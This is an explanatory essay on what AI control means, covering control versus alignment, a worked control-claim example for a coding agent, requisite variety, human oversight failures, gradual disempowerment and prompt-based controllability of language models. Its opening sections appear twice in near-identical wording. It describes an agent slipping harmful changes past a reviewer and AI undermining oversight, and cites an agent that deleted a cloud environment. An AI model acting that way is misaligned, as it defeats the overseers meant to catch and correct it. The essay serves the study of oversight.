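# What counts as success in controlling an AI system, and what control proposals assume about its capabilities

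## What it means to say an AI system is under control

People control an AI system when they can direct, limit, correct or stop it. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides companies in following the EU's AI Act, includes loss of control among four risks that providers must always assess. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the other three as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even authors who discuss loss of control at length often do not define control or specify what people would be losing.

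### Models, agents and permissions

Most of the systems at issue run on large language models, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through an automated process that repeatedly adjusts them to make the program better at predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. They then adjust the numbers further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate well. On its own, the finished model only takes in text, and often images, and produces text.

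An agent is a model running in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes text that names a tool and what to do with it, the software runs that command and returns the result, and the model then writes the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, defines an agent as an AI that plans, adapts over several steps and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. The oversight condition is stricter than common usage, since most people would still call a coding assistant an agent if it waited for an engineer to approve each change.

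Training therefore determines only part of what an agent can do. Suppose a model can write a correct command for deleting a customer database. In a chat window, the command is just text. An agent with access to a command line can run it, but the deletion succeeds only if its account has permission to delete. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from earlier work by Stix and colleagues between factors in the model and factors outside it. The outside factors are the model's permissions, its affordances (the actions its surroundings make available) and the context in which it works. A company can change these quickly without retraining the model, which makes them attractive as safeguards but also easy to loosen. Because software enforces permissions, they limit an agent only as long as it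 cannot get around them.

### Control and alignment

Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what its makers or users want. It is different from control. In a driving-school car, the instructor has a second brake pedal. A learner who wants to race is badly aligned with the instructor, but the instructor keeps control as long as the pedal works and they can press it in time. A careful chauffeur is well aligned with a passenger in the back seat, but the passenger lacks control because they can only ask the chauffeur to stop.

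Does asking count as control? Uuk and colleagues in effect answer yes. They hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary: a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and an unaligned one might still be under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. They attach a caution to the second half. Whether the measures are good enough depends on how capable the system is, and researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for a very capable one. (The faster the car, the less the second pedal is worth.)

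The first half is also disputed. *Position* (2026) treats controllability and alignment with people's preferences as different safety properties, arguing that a model may match those preferences in ordinary conversation and still fail to yield when it gets a stop signal or is partway through a risky series of actions. I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

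## What it means to say an AI system is under control

Control over an AI system is people's ability to direct, limit, correct or stop it. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides companies in following the EU's AI Act, names loss of control as one of four risks that providers must always assess. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the other three as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. But Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that even authors who discuss loss of control at length often do not define control or specify what exactly people would lose.

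### Models, agents and permissions

Most of the systems at issue run on large language models, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers with an automated process that adjusts them repeatedly, so that the program gets better at predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. They then adjust the numbers further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate well. On its own, the finished model only takes in text, and often images, and produces text.

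An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes text naming a tool and what to do with it, the software runs that command and returns the result, and the model then writes the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, defines an agent as an AI that plans, adapts over several steps and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. The oversight condition is stricter than common usage, since most people would still call a coding assistant an agent if it waited for an engineer to approve each change.

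Training determines only part of what an agent can do. Suppose a model can write a correct command for deleting a customer database. In a chat window, the command is just text. An agent with a command line can run it, but the deletion goes through only if the agent's account has the right to delete. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a division by Stix and colleagues between factors in the model and factors outside it, which include its permissions, its affordances (the actions its surroundings make available) and the context in which it works. A company can change the outside factors in an afternoon without retraining the model, which makes them attractive as safeguards but also easy to loosen. Because software enforces the permissions, they limit an agent only as long as the agent cannot get around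 that software.

### Control and alignment

Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what its makers or users want. A driving-school car, in which the instructor has a second brake pedal, shows how alignment differs from control. A learner who wants to race is badly aligned with the instructor, but the instructor keeps control as long as the pedal works and they brake quickly enough. A careful chauffeur is well aligned with a passenger in the back seat, but the passenger can stop the car only by asking.

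Does asking count as control? Uuk and colleagues in effect answer yes. They hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary: a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and people might still control an unaligned one if the safety measures around it are good enough. They attach a caution to the second half. Whether the measures are good enough depends on how capable the system is, and researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for a very capable one. (The faster the car, the less the second pedal is worth.)

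*Position* (2026), a position paper on controllability, challenges the claim that perfect alignment would bring control. It treats alignment and controllability as different safety properties, because a model may match people's preferences in ordinary conversation and still not yield when it gets a stop signal or is partway through a risky series of actions. Part of the disagreement arises because Uuk and colleagues mean a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims in every situation, while the position paper is about models seen to behave well in ordinary use. Nobody can observe a system in every situation, so the claim about perfect alignment is hard to use in practice.

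Whether an AI system is under control also depends on whose control is meant. When a model refuses a user's instruction because its developer trained it to refuse, the developer has more control over it and the user has less.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, distinguish four kinds of control, which the instruction "clear out my old files" can illustrate. Under explicit control, the system takes the words literally and deletes everything past a certain age, including tax records. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and spares the files the computer needs to run. Under aligned control, it infers that the user wants disk space and removes duplicates first. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an instruction and does whatever it judges best for the user in the long run. Each successive kind protects the user better against a badly worded command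 but makes the system's behavior harder for the user to predict. Brcic and Yampolskiy define control of one system over another as the ability to influence it so as to reach the states one desires. They add that people often desire unsafe things, so a system under control is not necessarily safe.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do without special prompting. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation and still produce poor ones because it tends to favour one gender or age group, and making it better at scheduling would not fix that.

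The two also behave differently as quantities. In the standard model from educational testing, the probability that a system with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty *b* is

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

and *a* sets how sharply the curve rises. At θ = *b* the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, and rescale the product so that its peak is 1. Success is then likely only inside a band, between a lower limit and an upper one. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one for the sure $10, and both miss the best bet.

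That difference affects what anyone can promise about a system. Capabilities have a natural direction, so it makes sense to say a system is "no more capable than this", but propensities have no such ceiling and can be shifted. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted the propensities of six families of models in either direction and measured the change. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes doing this with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it. Even so, propensity estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone.

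Capabilities and propensities are hard to distinguish in practice, as Uuk and colleagues concede for some cases. An agent that deletes a database in a test has the capability to do so, but one that never does may either lack the capability or have it and not use it. The EU's Code still lists capabilities and propensities separately. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, it counts the ability to evade human oversight as a capability, and misalignment with human intent as a propensity, along with unreliability, lawlessness and discriminatory bias.

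### Three uses of "control"

The term "control" comes from engineering, where, according to Casper and Mindermann, it means managing a running system so that it reaches a desired outcome despite disturbances and uncertainty, usually through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. It can cope with an open window as long as the boiler is strong enough. Engineering also supplies the principle of requisite variety, that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. Applied to AI, control in this sense covers monitoring a system after it is built and intervening where necessary, for instance by filtering a chatbot's answers before they reach the customer. Unlike an open window, however, an AI system may be able to study the mechanism meant to control it.

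In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) uses "control" much more broadly, to cover nearly everything that later writers divide between alignment, oversight and safeguards. He describes the problem of control as that of "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us", and the last part of the book seeks the answer in a different way of thinking about AI, so that machines remain beneficial. In this usage, alignment is a means of keeping control. The definition also assumes that the machines are more capable than we are.

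The newest and narrowest use of "control" comes from a field called AI control. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this field as designing and evaluating safety measures that hold up even when an AI system intentionally works against them. The institute starts from two premises, that nobody can currently guarantee that highly capable systems will act as people intend, and that safeguards against misuse by people do not address a system that is itself the adversary. Control in this sense requires outcomes to stay acceptable even if alignment has failed and the system is working to make them unacceptable.

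A product can be under control in one sense but not in another. A customer-service chatbot with a good filter is under control in the engineer's sense. Nobody knows whether it is under control in the narrow sense unless someone has tested the filter against a model that works to defeat it. Russell's problem does not arise for the chatbot. The Singapore Consensus covers two of these senses in one chapter, first ordinary monitoring and then systems that may try to undermine it.

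### The general form of a control claim

A common form makes statements of these different kinds comparable. The wording is a convenience for comparison, not an established formula:

*A system with capabilities no greater than C, in setting D with safeguards G, will cause outcome X with probability below p over period T, while still doing work W.*

The example here is a coding agent with access to a company's repository, where the company keeps its source code. All figures are illustrative.

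| Part | What it fixes | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| C | Upper limit on capability | Can finish programming tasks that take a skilled engineer a day or two; cannot break out of the machine it runs on, or reliably hide a harmful change from an experienced reviewer |
| D | Setting | A copy of the repository on an isolated machine; 200 proposed changes per working day; no passwords for the live service |
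| G | Safeguards | An engineer approves every change; a log records every command; security staff can cut off the agent's access |
| X | Failure | Code from the agent that leaks customer data or switches off a security check reaches the live service |
| p | Tolerated probability | 1 in 1,000 |
| T | Period | One year |
| W | Useful work | Fixes at least half of the routine bugs the company assigns to it |

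Without W, the claim is trivial, since an agent that nobody switches on leaks nothing. The other letters also constrain one another. If the company gives the agent a password for the live service, D changes and the old claim no longer covers the case, even though the model is the same. If the company installs a stronger model, C may fail even if everything else stays the same. The second kind of change is more worrying at present, because a scientific panel of the UN (2026) warned in July that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

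Two hundred changes a day over 250 working days make 50,000 changes a year. To keep the yearly chance of failure below 1 in 1,000, the chance per change must stay below about 1 in 50 million. Testing alone cannot establish a rate that low. If failures are independent and testers see none, they would need about 150 million realistic trials to be 95% confident of it. So the company has to base its case on the safeguards. If the agent writes a harmful change once in 100,000 times and the reviewer misses one harmful change in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives a 1 in 100 million chance of failure per change, or about 1 in 2,000 over the year, which is within the limit.

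The multiplication assumes that the harmful changes are a representative sample of those the reviewer might face. This may be roughly true for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but an agent working against the reviewer would favour the changes the reviewer is most likely to miss. If the reviewer misses 1 in 10 of those, the yearly chance of failure rises to about 1 in 20, even though the agent writes harmful code no more often and the same engineer reviews it. In this example, the chance of failure differs by a factor of a hundred between the engineering sense of "control" and the narrow one.

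The form deliberately has no letter for propensity. In the narrow use, the claim must hold for any system up to C, whatever it tends to do, so the company may not rely on the agent's tendency to behave well. It would have to assume a far higher rate of harmful changes than one in 100,000. Many practical claims do rely on that tendency, and they therefore depend partly on evidence about alignment. Russell's problem corresponds to a claim in which C has no upper limit, or at least none below human ability. It is an open question whether any D and G could then keep p small and leave W worth having.

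X, p and W together set the standard of success. X defines what counts as failure, p how rare failure must be, and W how much useful work must still get done with the precautions in place. The main proposals differ first on this standard, so the following sections cover it before C, the capability assumption.

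## Control as people getting the results they choose

Under the broadest standard of success, people are in control if they get what they set out to get, whether or not any machine obeys them. Chin and colleagues propose this standard to fill the gap they found in the literature. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of states any of which would satisfy them.

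The word "plausibly" excludes events like the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does. The word "reliably" excludes lottery wins, because nobody can win reliably without cheating. Neither word has a fixed value. An engineer may want equipment to run 95% of the time, while a traveller just wants to arrive unless something extraordinary happens. In a control claim, failure X is missing the goal, and whoever set the goal chooses the tolerated probability p.

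The definition also separates whoever sets a goal from the means they use to reach it. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver steers. The captain of the Titanic lost control of the ship, but some passengers still reached America. So a claim that someone is in control is incomplete unless it includes who they are and which goal they control. Under this definition, people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, and AI far below human ability can cause the loss.

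### Four conditions

Chin and colleagues break control down into four conditions, which include people being able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A traveller stuck in traffic, for example, can save a holiday by booking a later flight instead of insisting on the original one. AI can damage this ability by making goals look attainable when they are not. In early 2026 Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD, complained publicly that after an update, Anthropic's model Claude used 80 times as many requests and 64 times as much output for the same human effort, with worse results. Her team had planned around a capability that Anthropic could change.

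People also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which each round takes in the effects of the last. Sensing can fail, as it did when police forces used live facial recognition to identify people in crowds and arrested the wrong ones. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment of a cloud service, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours. Chin and colleagues classify this as a goal-setting failure, because the agent in effect had authority to reset the company's goals, but it fits the intervening step at least as well. They accept that their conditions overlap, so any list of causes based on them will depend partly on who writes it.

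The third condition is requisite variety, which means having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It cut staff, later admitted it had gone too far, and began hiring again. Its nominal capacity had grown, but it had lost people who could handle problems beyond the assistants' abilities.

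Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole well enough. An Air Canada chatbot, for example, granted discounts that went against company policy. Enforcing this fit with tighter rules makes requisite variety harder to achieve. A chatbot that can only recite the policy page will never invent a discount, but it also can't help a customer whose case the page doesn't cover.

### Why requisite variety is an assumption about capability

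W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, stated the law of requisite variety in 1956. To illustrate it, suppose people want a room at 20°C. Six kinds of weather would cool it by 0 to 10 degrees, and the heater has three settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. The cells give the resulting temperature, with the best choice for each kind of weather in bold.

| Cooling from the weather | Heater off | Heater low (+4) | Heater high (+8) |
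|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | **20** | 24 | 28 |
| 2 degrees | **18** | 22 | 26 |
| 4 degrees | 16 | **20** | 24 |
| 6 degrees | 14 | **18** | 22 |
| 8 degrees | 12 | 16 | **20** |
| 10 degrees | 10 | 14 | **18** |

However cleverly people choose, they cannot get the number of different outcomes below two. Within any column all the temperatures differ, so each setting can bring only one kind of weather to exactly 20°C. With three settings, people can fix three kinds of weather out of six. In general, where no response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome,

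number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Holding the room at exactly 20°C would take six settings. If people accept anything from 18°C to 20°C, three are enough. The capacity they need therefore depends on how strictly they define failure.

A better heater will not help if its owner cannot tell the kinds of weather apart. Suppose the heater has all six settings, but the thermometer shows only whether the cooling is slight, moderate or severe. Each reading then covers two kinds of weather and gets one response, so the room again ends up at one of two temperatures. Chin and colleagues make a related distinction between a controller's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, and its effective variety, which is what it will actually do in operation. They also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem that a good regulator must have a model of what it regulates.

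Applied to AI, the disturbances are all the things an agent might do that would spoil somebody's goal, and the responses are what its overseers can do about them. A more capable agent can do more of these things, faster and in ways that are harder to tell apart. The overseers' skill, tools and working hours limit their responses. Anyone who says that people will reliably get the results they choose is therefore assuming something about the agent's capability relative to theirs. The ceiling C in a control claim depends on the overseers, so the same agent may be below it for one team and above it for another.

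The assumption can fail simply because people lack time. In the earlier example, a coding agent proposes 200 changes in a working day, which leaves one engineer working eight hours 2.4 minutes for each. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, the company needs more than four engineers who do nothing else, and twice as many if the agent doubles its output.

People can get around the law by removing disturbances at the source, as a company does when it withholds a password. Similarly, a large preprint archive stopped considering computer science surveys that had not already passed peer review when AI-written papers began to overwhelm its checks. People can also use a response that gives the same result whatever happened. A stop button does this, but a stopped machine is seldom the goal. Both methods reduce useful work, the W of the control claim. Overseers can also get help from other AI systems,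 but then the assumption about capability applies to those systems too.

### What people must notice, and by when

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), safety can rely on human intervention only if the people responsible know enough to recognise a problem, can act in time and have a practical way to halt or limit what the system is doing. An organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards. Philosophers, lawmakers and governance researchers have set different requirements for the people involved.

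The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions. One of them, the tracking condition, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts those reasons bear on. The system must also be disposed to act differently if the reasons or the facts were different. The paper's example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background, and so would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

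Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, nobody meets the condition, even though everyone means well.

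This account requires people to foresee what a system might do before they use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that an operator must approve each attack shortly before it happens, and they say that a person who merely pushes a button when a light goes on is present but not in control. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge its accuracy, whether it could obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with it and whether the staff could switch it off at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all this at present. The condition is also hard to meet for large language models, since developers discover much of what a model can do only by testing it.

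Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's answer. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

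A system can pass by giving a competent person the means to do these things. The article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch or how quickly they must act, so it in effect assumes that a trained person will be able to see errors before the damage is done. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the Act assumes oversight is effective without providing evidence or clearly defining requirements. That leaves standards bodies to decide what "effective" means.

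Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during operation to prevent failures, which is narrower than the sense used elsewhere in this report. They use "oversight" for work done afterwards or at the level of policy that detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. On their terms, an engineer who approves each change from a coding agent exercises control, and an auditor who reads last month's log provides oversight. Oversight can prevent failures only through some means of control.

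On this account, a system counts as controlled only if someone has defined limits in advance for every relevant situation, or if a person can judge in real time what to allow. Fuel injectors work too fast for human judgement, so engineers rely on fixed limits, which they can set because they know the whole system. Manheim and Homewood argue that nobody can design such limits for a system whose context changes or whose scope of action is open. Putting a person in the loop does not automatically solve this, since someone whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made provides only "a veneer of human oversight". Oversight after the event gives people more time, but it works only if the failure leaves a trace they can recognise and the damage is repairable. An auditor who learns from a log that customer data leaked last month cannot reverse the leak.

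### How well people supervise automation

Many of the best-documented cases come from accidents. Chin and colleagues mention the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not accurately classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. The safety driver, who was there to catch such mistakes, had been looking at a phone. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. More time does not always help, and although the crew had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, they misread the situation and never recovered from a stall.

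The classic explanation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in 1983, is that the more reliable the automation, the less practice its operators get and the harder the cases they have to take over. A study of endoscopists that Chin and colleagues cite fits this account. The doctors found fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, after continuous use of AI, which suggests that their own skill had declined.

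Human control has also succeeded. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the officer on duty correctly distrusted the system, whose satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected on clouds for missiles. He could notice that something was wrong, he had some minutes to think, and the procedure allowed for his doubt. The paper questions whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit this kind of disobedience.

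These cases don't show how often supervisors miss errors, because the accidents are on record only where supervision failed and the 1983 case is famous because it worked. The endoscopy study measured skill rather than supervision. To measure its own miss rate, the company with the coding agent would have to plant harmful changes among the ordinary ones and count how many its engineers caught under normal workload and without warning. Until then, the figure of one missed change in 1,000 is a guess, and the cases above suggest it may be optimistic.

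### Would control of every AI system keep people in control?

Even if people overcame all these difficulties and every AI system did what its operator wanted, safety engineers would hesitate to call the whole arrangement safe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries based on the idea that accidents can arise from the way parts interact, even when each part behaves as intended. The paper also reports a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines people's control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how passive loss could happen through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

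Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest argument of this kind. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has more reason to keep them productive and reasonably content than one funded by oil revenue. Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

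If AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence ends, and much of the deliberate steering becomes less effective too. A strike, for example, achieves little when the employer does not need the strikers. Competition pushes in this direction even if nobody intends the result and each firm's AI does exactly what the firm wants. Suppose human review adds 5% to costs in an industry with profit margins of 3%. Once rivals drop the review and cut their prices to match, a firm that keeps it loses money on every sale.

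Attempts to correct one system with another may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and supports citizens who no longer have jobs, people keep their income but come to depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form of disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their say, from an absolute form, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. (How severe a loss must be to count as failure is a separate matter, which belongs with limits on serious harm.)

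One reply is that people will own the AI systems and can use them to invest and to defend their interests. But ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and people without wages have much more to lose if enforcement fails. A pensioner whose savings disappear, for example, may not be able to earn more as a worker could. People can also remain owners in name while losing control of what they own. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the name of the king, who has hardly any say over it. However, English kings did not lose their power through a smooth and unnoticed drift, since Charles I was executed after losing a civil war.

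In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar point about conflict. In the gradual scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path may branch, reverse or break off suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that its usual tools weaken as states and companies come to need people less. Resistance is therefore far more likely to succeed if it starts while employers and armies still need people, and neither side can show whether it will start that early.

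These replies concern how likely gradual disempowerment is. They do not support the claim that controlling every AI system would be enough, because each relies on a further condition, such as widely spread ownership or effective political resistance. The claim also does not specify who controls the systems, and a thousand companies can each control their own while the public controls very little.

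The case also shows a weakness in defining control as setting and achieving goals. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to shape culture, and with it what people want. A population that had learned to want little could meet the definition by setting modest goals and achieving them all. Chin and colleagues can count a loss of control when a person's everyday goals drift away from their deeper ones, as may happen to someone radicalised by a recommendation system. But if the deeper goals drift too, they can no longer count a loss under their definition.

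### Is control worth having?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI system might handle hard problems better and so increase people's effective control of their situation. This is consistent if control means getting the results one chooses, since a patient who lets a surgeon operate is using the surgeon to get well. But the definition also requires that people can change their goals, so a handover may qualify if they can reverse it, but not otherwise, however good the results.

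Sven Nyholm raised a different doubt in 2022, which Chin and colleagues summarise. He argued that control over others, unlike self-control, is not usually good, and that slavery is the clearest example, so some forms of control over AI systems may not be good either. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over them is desirable. Nyholm's doubt is strongest if an AI system can be wronged, and much weaker if it is only a tool.

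Chin and colleagues try to stay out of this dispute. They want people to keep control of the things they care about, such as food, work and friendship, and this does not always require direct control over AI. People can do without direct control as long as they have other ways of getting those things. Where AI systems do most of the work, people who change their minds about what they want also need some way to make the systems do something else.

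## Control as steering a system to a wanted output

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, studies how to change what a system does. In this section, people are in control of a system if some input available to them will bring it to the output they want. This is a narrower standard than getting the results they choose, because the output they want may not have the effect they hoped for.

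Chess pieces on an empty board illustrate the two properties that define success. The reachable set is everything that some permitted series of inputs can bring the system to from one starting point. For a bishop on a light square, that is the 32 light squares. A system is controllable on a set of targets if it can reach every target from every starting point. A knight is controllable on the whole board, but a bishop is not, because a bishop that starts on a dark square can never reach a light one. Both properties concern only whether suitable inputs exist, and finding them is a separate problem.

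### The first studies of language models

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked whether a person could steer a chatbot into any state by choosing the right prompts. Users had recently got a popular chatbot to write things that ordinary readers found spooky or outrageous. Nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, so the paper considers only meanings, which it defines as groups of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent. With enough random sampling, a model will produce almost any meaningful sentence. Soatto and colleagues therefore call a chatbot controllable only if a suitable prompt will almost certainly bring it to the chosen meaning.

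They proved one necessary condition and one sufficient condition for a chatbot to be controllable, and they argued that well-trained chatbots are controllable. The argument depends on a postulate that a well-trained model in effect matches input meanings to output meanings one to one, with none left over. They call this the most fragile element of their analysis, and the experiments needed to test it were too large to be feasible. Their experiments tested whether language models can judge the meaning of whole sentences, so the results lend the postulate little support.

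Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured reachability directly, but only for outputs of a single token (a word or part of a word). They took short passages from Wikipedia and used a program to search for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token when placed before the passage. A model is *k*-ε controllable on a set of such tasks if at most a fraction ε of them have no working prompt of *k* tokens or fewer.

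On three models (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b), the search found a prompt that produced the actual next token over 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens the model rated most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, the figure for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Among the tokens the search reached, however, likely ones needed prompts about as long as unlikely ones did, and a prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. So an output being rare is poor evidence that nobody can make the model produce it. These percentages are lower limits, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

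To show that no prompt works, one needs a proof. Bhargava and colleagues give one for self-attention, the component of a language model in which tokens exchange information. The passage pulls the component's output in some direction, and a prompt can cancel only so much of that pull. If *d* is the size of the part of the pull that does not lie along the direction of the target, then no prompt of *k* tokens can reach the target whenever

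*d* > *k*γ

where γ depends on the passage, the model's internal numbers and the largest input the prompt can supply. The right-hand side grows with every token added to the prompt, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs provably out of reach. The proof covers a single layer of self-attention, whereas a full model stacks many layers with other components between them.

### A dialogue as a control process

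In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to whole conversations and to models that generate images. They criticize current methods of controlling such models for taking three properties for granted. Reachability means that the method can produce the wanted output from a given prompt. Universal controllability means that it can do so from any starting point. Calibration means that the output follows the request, so that a user who asks for a slightly more formal text gets one.

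To check these premises, they describe a dialogue in terms from control theory. The table applies these terms to their main test, in which a user asks for a story with a certain degree of formality.

| Term | Meaning | In the formality test |
|---|---|---|
| State, *x* | The opening prompt, and after that the model's latest output | A greeting, then a story |
| Input, *u* | Whatever the user does to steer | "Generate a story that is 25% formal" |
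| Dynamics, φ | The model, which turns the conversation so far into the next output | A language model |
| Readout, *h* | A measurement of the output | A formality score from 0 to 1, which a separate program assigns |

In symbols,

*x*ₜ = φ(*x*ₜ₋₁, …, *x*₀; *u*ₜ₋₁, …, *u*₀) and *y*ₜ = *h*(*x*ₜ).

The reachable set R(*x*₀, U, *t*) contains every measured value that some series of inputs from the permitted set U can produce at turn *t*, starting from *x*₀. The model is controllable on a set of values if inputs from U can take it from any starting prompt to any value in that set. Both the reachable set and controllability therefore depend on U as well as on the model. A user who may only fill in a number in a fixed request has a smaller reachable set than one who may write anything.

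Cheng and colleagues relax these definitions in two ways to make them measurable. First, they divide a continuous scale such as formality into bins and accept near misses, because prompts and texts are discrete and cannot hit every value exactly. Second, they allow a bin to be unreachable from a small share α of starting prompts. Suppose a conversation can open in four ways and the user then asks for a sentence of one to ten words. If lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8 words can each be reached from exactly three of the four openings, and every other length from fewer, those four lengths are the controllable set for α = 0.25.

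### How many samples it takes

Nobody can try every prompt, so the method estimates a reachable set by sampling. The tester draws *m* inputs at random from a distribution of their own choosing, runs the dialogue with each, and notes the bins in which the outputs land. The first theorem in *GenCtrl* gives the sample size:

*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

Here *N* is the number of bins, *p* is the smallest share of outputs that makes a bin worth finding, and δ is the accepted chance of missing such a bin. If a bin contains at least a share *p* of the outputs, one sample misses it with probability at most 1 − *p*, and *m* independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*m*. There are at most *N* such bins, so the chance of missing one or more is at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the logarithmic term. The other term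 is there because fewer than *N* samples can't hit *N* bins.

In the formality test, *N* = 10, δ = 0.05 and *p* = 0.05. This gives ln(0.05/10)/ln(0.95) ≈ 103.3, so 104 samples suffice. Cheng and colleagues checked this on the model Gemma3-4B by repeating the procedure 200 times and comparing the results with 10,000 sampled responses. The guarantee held, and about 40 samples would have been enough.

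After 104 samples, the tester can be 95% confident of having missed no bin that inputs of this kind hit at least 5% of the time. The theorem requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so a customer could apply it to a product available only through a chat window.

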